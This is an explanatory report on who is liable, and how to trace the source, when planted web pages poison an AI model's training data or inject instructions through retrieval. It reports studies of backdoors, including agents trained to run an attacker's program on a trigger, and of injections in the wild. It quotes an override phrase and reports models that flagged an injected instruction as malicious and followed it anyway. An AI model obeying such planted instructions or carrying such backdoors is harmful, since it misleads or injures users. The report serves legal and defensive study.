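# Liability and attribution when planted web content causes an AI model to do harm

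## How planted web content reaches a deployed model, and who handles it

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text from the public web in two ways. Companies train the models on huge collections of copied web pages, and many finished products also search the web or open pages while answering a question. Almost anyone can publish a web page, and so can try to change how such a system behaves by putting text where a crawler or search tool will pick it up. If that text leads the system to harm someone, a court may have to decide who is liable.

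Planted content is web content that someone publishes or alters to influence an AI model. It can reach the model through training or retrieval. In training, a developer collects the content as data and it changes what the model learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. In retrieval, a system fetches the page while in use. The page may be false, or it may contain instructions for the model, which is usually called indirect prompt injection.

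Attackers, meaning anyone who plants such content, have varied motives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies protest tools that circulate on Reddit. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Another, Nepenthes, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Other attackers may want to reach people through the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants future models to repeat particular claims or recommendations.

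### The training route

An attacker can plant content on their own site or on someone else's. On their own site, they control everything the server sends and can give crawlers different content from what human visitors see. Site owners who participate in Poison Fountain, for example, set up their servers to recognise crawlers and forward those requests to the service. On someone else's site, the attacker needs an opening such as a comment box. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. Publishing leaves records with the domain registrar, the hosting firm or the comment platform. The site's server log also lists visits, but an attacker who runs the site holds that log.

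Next a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, has to fetch the page. The best-known supplier of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a US nonprofit with about 18 staff that gives its archive away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, far too many for the staff to read. A site owner can turn the crawler away with robots.txt, a file stating which crawlers may fetch what. Common Crawl gives priority to pages near the centre of the web's network of links, so an obscure new site may never be included.

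Common Crawl saves each response in a file that nobody alters afterwards, and publishes an index. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the index gives each page's address, the time it was fetched and the position of the stored bytes. This is the best public record on the training route. Many developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial crawlers publish neither what they fetch nor what they store. The site's log may show a visit from GPTBot, but an investigator has to check the visitor's network address against the list OpenAI publishes because, as the trade news site PPC Land warns, any program can use that name.

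Raw crawl data is cleaned either by the developer or by a dataset maker such as Hugging Face, which publishes the training dataset FineWeb. The software extracts the main text, sorts pages by language, and removes near-duplicates and pages that fail rough tests of quality. None of these steps checks whether a page is true. When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through public filtering pipelines, 93.6 per cent of its code passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from the repository site GitHub, even though two thirds of the planted code they checked by hand was defective. For prose, the pass rate depended on the pipeline: 50.8 per cent under the filters of the C4 dataset, 13.0 per cent under FineWeb's and 0.1 per cent under those of a third dataset, DCLM-baseline. Most of the rejected prose failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which rejects genuine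 technical documentation at an even higher rate.

The same researchers found one Nepenthes page in the released FineWeb data, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's capture to the second. An outsider can therefore sometimes trace a page from a website to a public training set, but only the developer can do this when the dataset is private.

The developer trains the model in-house, using software that adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts the training text well. Afterwards, the page remains mostly as a slight influence on those numbers. The developer may keep a full list of the training content, but the public gets much less detail. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to publish a summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training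 Content* (2025) requires large developers to name the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by volume of content, but no individual pages. If an attacker put 300 pages on one domain, that domain might therefore appear in the list, but spreading the pages over 300 domains would probably keep them all off it.

The developer then releases the model, and a deployer builds it into a service with its own instructions and interface. If the deployer keeps conversation logs, they record exactly what a customer read, but contain nothing that links it to a web page. The fault is also hard to remove once someone notices it. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper observes in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* that the model often has to be retrained because a patch won't fix it.

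### The retrieval route

The retrieval route skips the training run and the filters in front of it, so a page can take effect as soon as a search tool finds it. The system may search an index built earlier by a crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot or Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, or it may open the page live to answer a user's question, using an agent such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. Whoever runs the search tool controls which pages come up. Site owners can use robots.txt to ask these crawlers and agents to stay away, though OpenAI says the rules may not apply to its live fetches because a user initiates them. If a site allows both OpenAI's search and training crawlers, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes, and one planted page can then reach the model through both retrieval and training.

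The software places the page's text in the model's context, the text from which the model composes its reply, alongside the deployer's instructions and the user's question. The model may repeat a false statement from the page in its answer. It may also obey a command that an attacker has hidden in the page, because many systems process instructions and data together, as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man explains. If the deployer has connected the model to tools that send email or move money, a hidden command can lead it to do those things. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models, and found such commands, known as prompt injections, in a few.

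This route can leave much better records. The deployer or the developer, depending on who runs the software, can log the prompt, the address of each page and every use of a tool. However, outsiders do not see those logs, and an address proves little if the attacker has since changed the page. The EU's public summary doesn't help either, because the European Commission excludes material that a system retrieves in use, unless the model later learns from it. Article 3 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, makes the same distinction. It defines "training data" as data used to fit a system's parameters and "input data" as data the system works from to produce an output.

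### The four parties

Besides the attacker, three organisations may handle a planted page. A crawl provider copies web pages in bulk and supplies the archive to others. A developer trains the model and makes it available. A deployer uses the model in a service for its own users.

Real supply chains involve more parties than this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English private law treats unintended AI harms. It distinguishes data providers, model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. One company can also fill several roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer because it trains models and offers ChatGPT directly to the public, and it does for itself much of the work that Common Crawl does for others. Statutes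 may also define the roles differently. A shop that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand would ordinarily be called a deployer, but under Article 3 of the AI Act it may also count as a "provider", the Act's term for developers.

### The dosage case

An invented example makes the legal rules easier to compare. An attacker publishes 300 web pages that give a false maximum dose for a drug, well above the safe one. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant, built on a developer's model, that answers customers' questions. A customer asks how much of the drug is safe, gets the false figure, takes that amount and ends up in hospital, with losses of 200,000. In version A, the model learned the false dose in training, and in version B, the assistant read one of the pages while answering the customer. In a payment variant, planted content leads the assistant to send a payment to the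 wrong account, so the only loss is money.

If a crawler fetched all 300 pages in version A and the filters treated them like Poison Fountain's prose, about 150 would survive C4's filters, about 40 would survive FineWeb's, and probably none would survive DCLM-baseline's. Comments on other people's pages would do worse. In Graf and colleagues' simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments came through text extraction and about 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering, which would leave 12 out of 300. An attacker who picked crawled pages without knowing which ones take comments would succeed 0.13 per cent of the time. Since a few hundred documents can be enough to implant a behaviour in a model, the attacker in version A might need to publish more than 300 pages, while one page is enough in version B.

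Investigators need to find which page or training document caused the output (page attribution) and which person, group or state planted it (author attribution). These are separate questions of fact, and answering one may not answer the other. In version B, a log may identify the page at once while false registration details hide the site's owner. In version A, the author may be easier to identify than the document. Poison Fountain's developer announces the service openly on Reddit, but the service writes new text for every request, and Zhang and colleagues note that this rules out tracing its output by matching text.

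### The legal vocabulary

A planted page can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and seeks punishment. In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually for money, and generally has to show only that their account is more likely right than wrong. The civil law that matters most to the dosage case is tort law, which Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes as the law of civil wrongs that cause injury and entitle the victim to seek damages. A conviction may do little for the customer, who needs a defendant able to pay 200,000. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AI has no legal personality in English law, so the assistant cannot be that defendant.

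Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the US, companies owe this care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The general duty covers harm to people and their property, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The customer might argue that the developer should have filtered its data better, or that the pharmacy should have checked every dose against a reference work. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage, gets weaker protection. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognize a wider duty where a model causes economic harm by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would.

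Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, and in this field it is used mainly against the makers and sellers of defective products. In most US states, the injured person must show, among other things, physical harm to themselves or their property and a defect that existed at the time of sale (LexisNexis, 2021). The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", according to the standard American formulation quoted by the textbook publisher Lumen Learning. The customer would not have to prove that the developer filtered its data carelessly, but would have to persuade a court that the assistant is a product and that the false dose is a defect. The victim in the payment variant would probably lose because they suffered no physical harm.

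Civil claims of either kind also need a factual cause. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" what the defendant did, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the UK taskforce adopts it. The test is fairly easy to apply in version B, by removing the page and seeing whether the answer changes. Version A is harder because models also make mistakes that nobody planted. If this model would have given the same wrong dose without the 300 pages, the attacker is not a cause under the test, even if the plan was malicious.

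USLegal defines a superseding cause as an intervening event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability even though that wrongdoer's negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. English lawyers speak of an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. A deliberate crime is an obvious candidate, so the developer and the pharmacy have good reason to blame the attacker. Slaughter and May report that the UK taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. The order of events complicates the defence. In version A the attacker finishes before training begins, so the developer's failure to filter comes after the crime, whereas in version B the attacker may publish the pages long after the model's release.

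## What experiments and real incidents have shown

A company sued for negligence can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That defense gets weaker as researchers publish more about what planted content can do. The research also matters for proving causation, because a customer who blames 300 web pages for a false dose has to show that 300 pages can have that effect.

### Planted training data

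In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could get material into a training set. Most earlier researchers had assumed this was possible and studied the effects. The team looked at ten image datasets whose maintainers published lists of web addresses and left users to download the pictures. If the owner of a listed domain let it lapse, anyone could buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either the LAION-400M or the COYO-700M dataset. They bought some lapsed domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have corrupted. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 pictures out of about 400 million, and the trained model misclassified the targeted picture 60 per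 cent of the time.

They also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of itself on a fixed schedule. A false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later.

The team searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick and found none. After they alerted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which let a user confirm that a downloaded file is the one the maintainer listed. Three datasets that came out after the paper still lacked them. The domain trick matters less for language models, because a later owner of the domain can't change the copy in Common Crawl's archive. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb and 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, both public training sets. To reach those datasets, an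 attacker generally has to get the text online before the crawler visits.

It was still unclear how much text an attacker would need. Researchers had usually expressed the amount as a share of the training data, which implied that larger models, trained on more data, would be harder to corrupt. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents matters instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input.

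With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents didn't work. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German and taught models to comply with harmful requests. In the German test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

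Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

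By this measure, the attacker in version A of the dosage case falls short, because about 150 of the 300 pages survive C4's filters and about 40 survive FineWeb's. Getting 250 documents through would take nearly 500 pages for C4 and about 1,900 for FineWeb. At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13 per cent for comments on other people's pages, the attacker would need about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

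But 250 may be the wrong number for a false dose, because many other pages may give the correct dose, while nothing else in the training data contradicts a made-up trigger phrase. In an experiment closer to version A, Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included a little text favouring one of two rivals, such as Pfizer over Moderna, with no trigger. The models came to assign higher probabilities to sentences favouring the planted side, but post-training removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. This suggests that a false belief may fade more in larger models, although the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed sentences and did not test answers to real users.

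They also studied a newer cleaning step, in which software rewrites web text before training. Rewriting stopped the gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A page that states a false dose in ordinary prose may therefore get through a step that would stop the attack in the 250-document study.

The most worrying result so far came in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested harmful behaviour and put its models through full post-training on clean data. The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted documents were meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it met a trigger. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in ordinary work, the largest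 agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the smaller two. A second trigger, a string of rare characters, worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests with the largest agent.

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong. That helps a developer accused of careless testing, but it also strengthens the argument for checking where the data came from.

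The attack took about 500,000 planted documents, far more than 250, and they made up 0.1 per cent of the training data. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. All three models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and nobody has published the same experiment at that scale.

The two 2026 studies had opposite results on model size: the backdoor got stronger in larger models, while the planted preference got weaker after post-training. One possible reason is that clean post-training data rarely contains the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor, but it may contain many examples that shift a general preference back towards normal. The dosage case could resemble either result. The many pages about a common painkiller could outweigh the planted ones, but the name of an obscure drug might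 work somewhat like a trigger.

There is little evidence of any of this outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found 36 Nepenthes pages in the crawls they searched, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. This shows that planted pages can get into training data, but every experiment has needed far more than one page to change a model.

### Hidden instructions on the live web

Hidden instructions are easier to count because they often use stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 such phrases. After removing tutorials and articles about prompt injection, they had 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

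Most of these instructions would not injure anyone. The largest group, 8,469, told the model to produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. One site held 1,262 instructions to send the user to a different web address, which is much like how a payment fraud would work.

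Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the instructions found in Common Crawl, while visitors' comments accounted for 1.8 per cent, so an investigator would usually start with the site's owner. Across all sources, about 87 per cent of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor. They also tend to stay up. About two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an instruction at that time.

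Google scanned Common Crawl too and found mostly pranks, search engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. Its researchers saw a few attempts to steal data or delete files and thought them crude. However, malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, published its own evidence in the same week as Google.

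These counts are probably too low. A phrase search misses unusual wording and most languages other than English. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and hide them from Common Crawl.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow instructions contained in web pages. They took 100 pages, each with a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

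| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

When the software stripped a page down to plain text, the models followed the instruction 3.9 per cent of the time overall, and the small models did so 8 per cent of the time. With the page's code left in, the overall figure fell to 1.1 per cent, partly because the code shows that someone has hidden the text. But a fifth of the runs with code failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and this accounts for some of the drop. Whoever builds the retrieval software chooses the format and the model, so a court could ask why they chose a riskier combination.

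Pointing out an instruction is no guarantee of safety either. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

Even a rate of 0.6 per cent could mean many cases, because a popular assistant may read a great many pages. The test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would do something harmful. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better, but Google treats the problem as ongoing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". An injured customer could quote that to show that the industry knew of the danger, and a developer could quote it to show that even careful companies can't remove it.

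None of these figures applies directly to version B, where the page gives a false dose but no instruction. A phrase search wouldn't find such a page, and a model that repeats the false dose is doing what the user asked.

### Real incidents

The closest real parallel is an experiment in which researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then repeated the claims as fact, according to *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Feltman, Pathak and Sugiura (2026), in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, describe the supposed symptoms as sore, itchy eyes after too much time at a screen. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test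 Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that the chatbots repeated the information even though it was obviously wrong.

A chatbot could have picked up the papers through training or a live search, and its answer alone doesn't show which. The fake disease also misled some professionals. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, reports that three researchers at an institute in India cited the fake papers in the medical journal Cureus, which later retracted their article. This damaged the scientific record, but that is far less serious than putting a patient in hospital. The OECD entry attributes the failure to the chatbots' poor filtering and checking of health information. The people who planted the papers did so to expose that weakness, and no one has an obvious claim against them for physical injury.

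Bixonimania is unusually good evidence because the researchers made up the word. If a chatbot describes the disease, the information almost certainly comes from their papers or from something written about them. A false dose is harder to trace because it contains no invented word. Nurse.org also cites a 2026 report by ECRI, a patient safety organisation, which found that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. Errors like these make the "but for" test harder to satisfy in version A.

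The Pravda network is a much larger effort with a less certain effect. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* describes it as a Russian disinformation campaign that aims to get propaganda into the training data of AI models. It argues that such campaigns would be more dangerous than people thought if 250 documents are enough to poison a model. That goes further than the evidence, because the 250 documents made models write gibberish after a trigger, and Graf and colleagues' planted preferences mostly faded in the larger models. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in training or just found it in a search. Either way, the main harm is to public debate, and it is hard to see which individual could prove a loss and sue.

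Scammers publish fake customer service numbers for well-known companies, and search engines and chatbots give them to customers looking for help. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search have sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one posing as Lufthansa. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that travellers have lost thousands of dollars this way. Since the scam depends on fake search results, the false numbers probably reach the AI through retrieval.

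The scammer is clearly to blame but may be hard to find, and Globes reports that the technology companies deny liability. It is unclear whether any victim has sued the companies or prosecutors have charged anyone. A victim who kept the chatbot's answer, the phone record and the bank statement could show much of what happened, even if the scammer has taken the page down. A harder problem than proof is that these travellers, like the victim in the payment variant, suffered pure economic loss.

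## Tracing a harmful output to the page behind it

A traveller who rang a fake call centre can guess that the chatbot took the number from a web page, but may be unable to show which one. How feasible it is to trace the page depends mostly on whether its text reached the model through retrieval or training. On the retrieval route, the text was in the model's context when it answered, so an investigator can usually find the page if someone kept the right records. On the training route, researchers have traced planted data in image classifiers and in language models that they had prepared for the purpose. Tracing methods do much worse on ordinary facts, and none of the studies discussed here follows a planted web page through the full training data of a leading commercial model.

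### The retrieval route

In version B of the dosage case, the investigator needs to reconstruct the conditions under which the assistant gave the false dose. The log should hold the customer's question, the address and fetch time of every page the software fetched, and the full context, including the deployer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the page text exactly as the software passed it to the model. The investigator also needs the answer, the model version and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. If the log holds only an address and the attacker has since changed the page, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive may have a copy, but perhaps from the wrong day.

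With a complete log, an investigator can test a suspect passage by deleting it from the saved context, changing nothing else, and running the model again. A single rerun proves little, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If the false dose appears in 90 of 100 runs with the passage and in 2 of 100 without it, the passage almost certainly caused the error. If it still appears in 85 runs without the passage, another page in the context may contain the same figure, or the model may have learned it in training. Asking the question with no pages in the context helps distinguish these two explanations. These tests require the developer to keep the old model available, because its replacement might answer correctly even with the planted page in its context.

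An attacker with 300 pages may well get two or three of them into the same context. Removing any one of them might change nothing, and a careless investigator would rule them all out. The solution is to remove pages in combinations. Five pages have only 32 possible combinations, so an investigator can try them all. For longer lists, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut called ContextCite. It tries random subsets of the sources, records how the probability of the answer changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each source a score.

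*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more automatic system, RAGForensics, for assistants that look up passages in a database and add them to the context. A user reports a question and the wrong answer it produced. The system retrieves the five passages that best match the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards that answer, with instructions to ignore whether the passage is true. It removes any passage the model flags from the database and retrieves again until it has five that the model does not flag.

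The researchers tested RAGForensics on three public question sets, with three kinds of attack and usually five planted passages per question. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. RAGForensics classified between 97.4 and 99.6 per cent of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the others. The researchers also tried to defeat it, for instance by adding a sentence to each planted passage claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, or by putting the correct answer inside the passage. Accuracy stayed above 96 per cent in these tests.

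These are good results, but they rest on three assumptions that may not hold in version B: the system's owner has the whole database, users report errors honestly, and the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The researchers say their method can't trace attacks that aim for random wrong answers. An assistant that searches the open web also has no fixed database. Its deployer can run the same check on the pages in its log, but can't remove the attacker's other pages from someone else's search index to see what comes up next.

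RAGForensics also can't distinguish a planted page from one that is honestly mistaken. A forum post that repeats the false dose in good faith pushes the model towards the same wrong answer as the attacker's page, so the system will probably flag both. The system can help to show that retrieval didn't cause a wrong answer. If the same answer comes back after the system has removed every flagged passage, Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that no attack on the database caused it.

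### Why the search has to start from the bad output

Version A has no short list of pages to remove one by one, and a general test for planted content, run over all the training data, could mostly flag documents that weren't planted. Suppose a developer trained the model on a billion documents, 250 of them planted, and the test catches all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That would be about a million wrong flags, so only about one flag in 4,000 would be right. For even half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than one in four million unplanted documents.

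The bad output gives the investigator a way to shrink the pile before testing anything. In version A, it contains the name of a drug and a specific false figure. If 10,000 of the billion documents name the drug and all the planted ones are among them, the same test looks far better:

| Documents tested | Innocent documents wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Share of all flags that are right |
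|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1% | about 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 10,000 that name the drug | 0.1% | about 10 | 96% |
| 10,000 that name the drug | 5% | about 490 | 34% |

The last row is probably closer to real life. Innocent pages about the drug look much more like the planted ones than a random web page does, so a test will make more mistakes among them. *DataDignity* (2026) includes this difficulty in an experiment where a system must rank documents by how well they support a model's answer. Some of the documents are decoys on the same topic that lack the facts needed for the answer. Without the decoys, a method could score well just by finding pages on the right subject.

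Starting from the bad output also keeps the investigation focused on the attack that injured the customer. A training set might contain protest pages, advertising and several separate attempts at sabotage, and most of this material would have nothing to do with the injury.

### Influence functions

The ideal test on the training route would be to train the model again without a suspect document and see whether it still gives the false dose. Doing that for every document would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without any retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in essentially this form:

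I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols mean the following:

- z is one training document, and z′ is the text under investigation, here the customer's question followed by the false dose.
- θ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly and low when it predicts it well.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each parameter. It shows how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
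- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that records how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The result, I, is the document's influence score. If it is positive, the formula predicts that a model trained without the document would be less likely to give the false dose. A page with the correct dose might get a negative score, because training on it made the model less likely to give the false one.

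Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the false dose, (2, 1) for document A and (−1, 3) for document B. If the investigator ignores the Hessian, A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and B scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so A looks responsible. Now suppose the loss curves one-tenth as sharply along the second parameter as along the first. Training data can move the second parameter more easily, so the formula multiplies its part of the score by ten. A then scores 16 and B scores 27. Two experts with the same model and documents could therefore blame different pages because they treated the Hessian differently.

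H is too large to calculate exactly. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid the exact calculation. The simplest, gradient similarity, leaves H out and scores a document by how closely its gradient matches that of the output. TrackStar estimates H from patterns in the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer.

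Their experiment is useful because they checked the scores against retraining. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained matching models without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". If only the original model had learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good method should rank them near the top.

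For grammar, the share of the top ten sentences that showed the pattern reached 86 per cent for one pattern but only 30 per cent for another. For facts, at best 35 per cent of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact in one collection of texts, and 26 per cent in the other, Wikipedia. In K-FAC's top ten for Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments, such as a city name and a date, which scored highly partly because of how the method adjusts for the size of each gradient.

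A false dose is a fact of this kind, so the top of the list in version A might be full of pages that name the drug but give no dose. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the high-scoring sentences were relevant in some way, which can help someone who wants to understand a model but is much less helpful to someone who wants to accuse a website. The researchers warn that these methods could lead to "unwarranted blame".

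The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change could reduce the loss, but developers rarely train that long. Retraining involves chance, so two runs on identical data can differ. The biggest problem for planted content is that the formula deals with one document at a time, while a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted takes many documents. If an attacker got 300 into the training data, removing any one would probably change nothing, even though the 300 together caused the harm.

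In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the suspect output. They adjust a copy of the model slightly towards that output and away from it, then measure which training documents the model predicts better or worse as a result. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data, but still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

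### Removing suspects in groups

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, avoid scoring documents one by one. They start with an input that the model got wrong and the full set of training data, and try to clear innocent data in large groups until only the planted data is left. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's parameters would move if the model had to forget it.
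2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects end up together.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give no particular answer for those examples while keeping its answers for the rest.
4. Check the original error. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and drops out. Then sort the remaining examples again, and stop when nothing more can be cleared.

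The check in the fourth step works because innocent data tends to dilute an attack. In one test on images, the loss on the wrong answer was initially 0.09. Making the model forget an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, which meant the model was more confident in its error. The loss rose to 6.91 and the error disappeared when the model was made to forget a planted cluster.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples the method identified as responsible were planted, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of all the planted examples. Tracing took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor for the largest dataset, which had 2.6 million face images. In the same study, influence functions scored below 69 per cent on both measures for a small image dataset, and on a larger one the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four processors.

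The planted images were also hard to disguise. When the researchers made them look more like innocent ones, the method still found about 97 per cent of them, but the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent, and then to zero.

All of this work was on systems that sort images or detect malicious software, and in several of the attacks one training example in ten was planted. In version A, the share might be one in several million. The method has also worked poorly on language models. When Gao, Quan and colleagues applied it to models that write code, it missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the planted files. They think this is because planted code looks too much like ordinary code to form its own cluster.

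Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use influence functions in a way that may suit planted data better. They take one image that the model gets wrong, change its label, blur or rotate it, and recalculate the influence scores. The scores of planted images fall each time, while those of clean images show no clear trend. This again has only been shown for images. The paper also reports an earlier finding that a fairly simple attack still worked after researchers retrained an image model without a random half of the planted data. This matters for causation because a company could remove half of an attacker's pages, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the pages were harmless.

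### Tracing planted code

The most convincing result for language models comes from Gao, Quan and colleagues, whose system, CodeTracer, deals with assistants that complete a programmer's code. An attacker plants files in public code collections, and a model trained on them learns to suggest unsafe code when a trigger appears. For example, the suggested code may switch off the check that a program has connected to the genuine website. The researchers mixed 20 planted files (140 for one attack that needs several variants of each file) into 80,000 ordinary ones, then trained an existing model further on the mixture (fine-tuning).

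CodeTracer begins with a bad suggestion that a user has reported. A language model describes what is unsafe about the code, including ways an attacker might disguise it. A second program compares the unsafe snippet with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 closest files. The language model then checks those 500 one at a time for the same unsafe behaviour.

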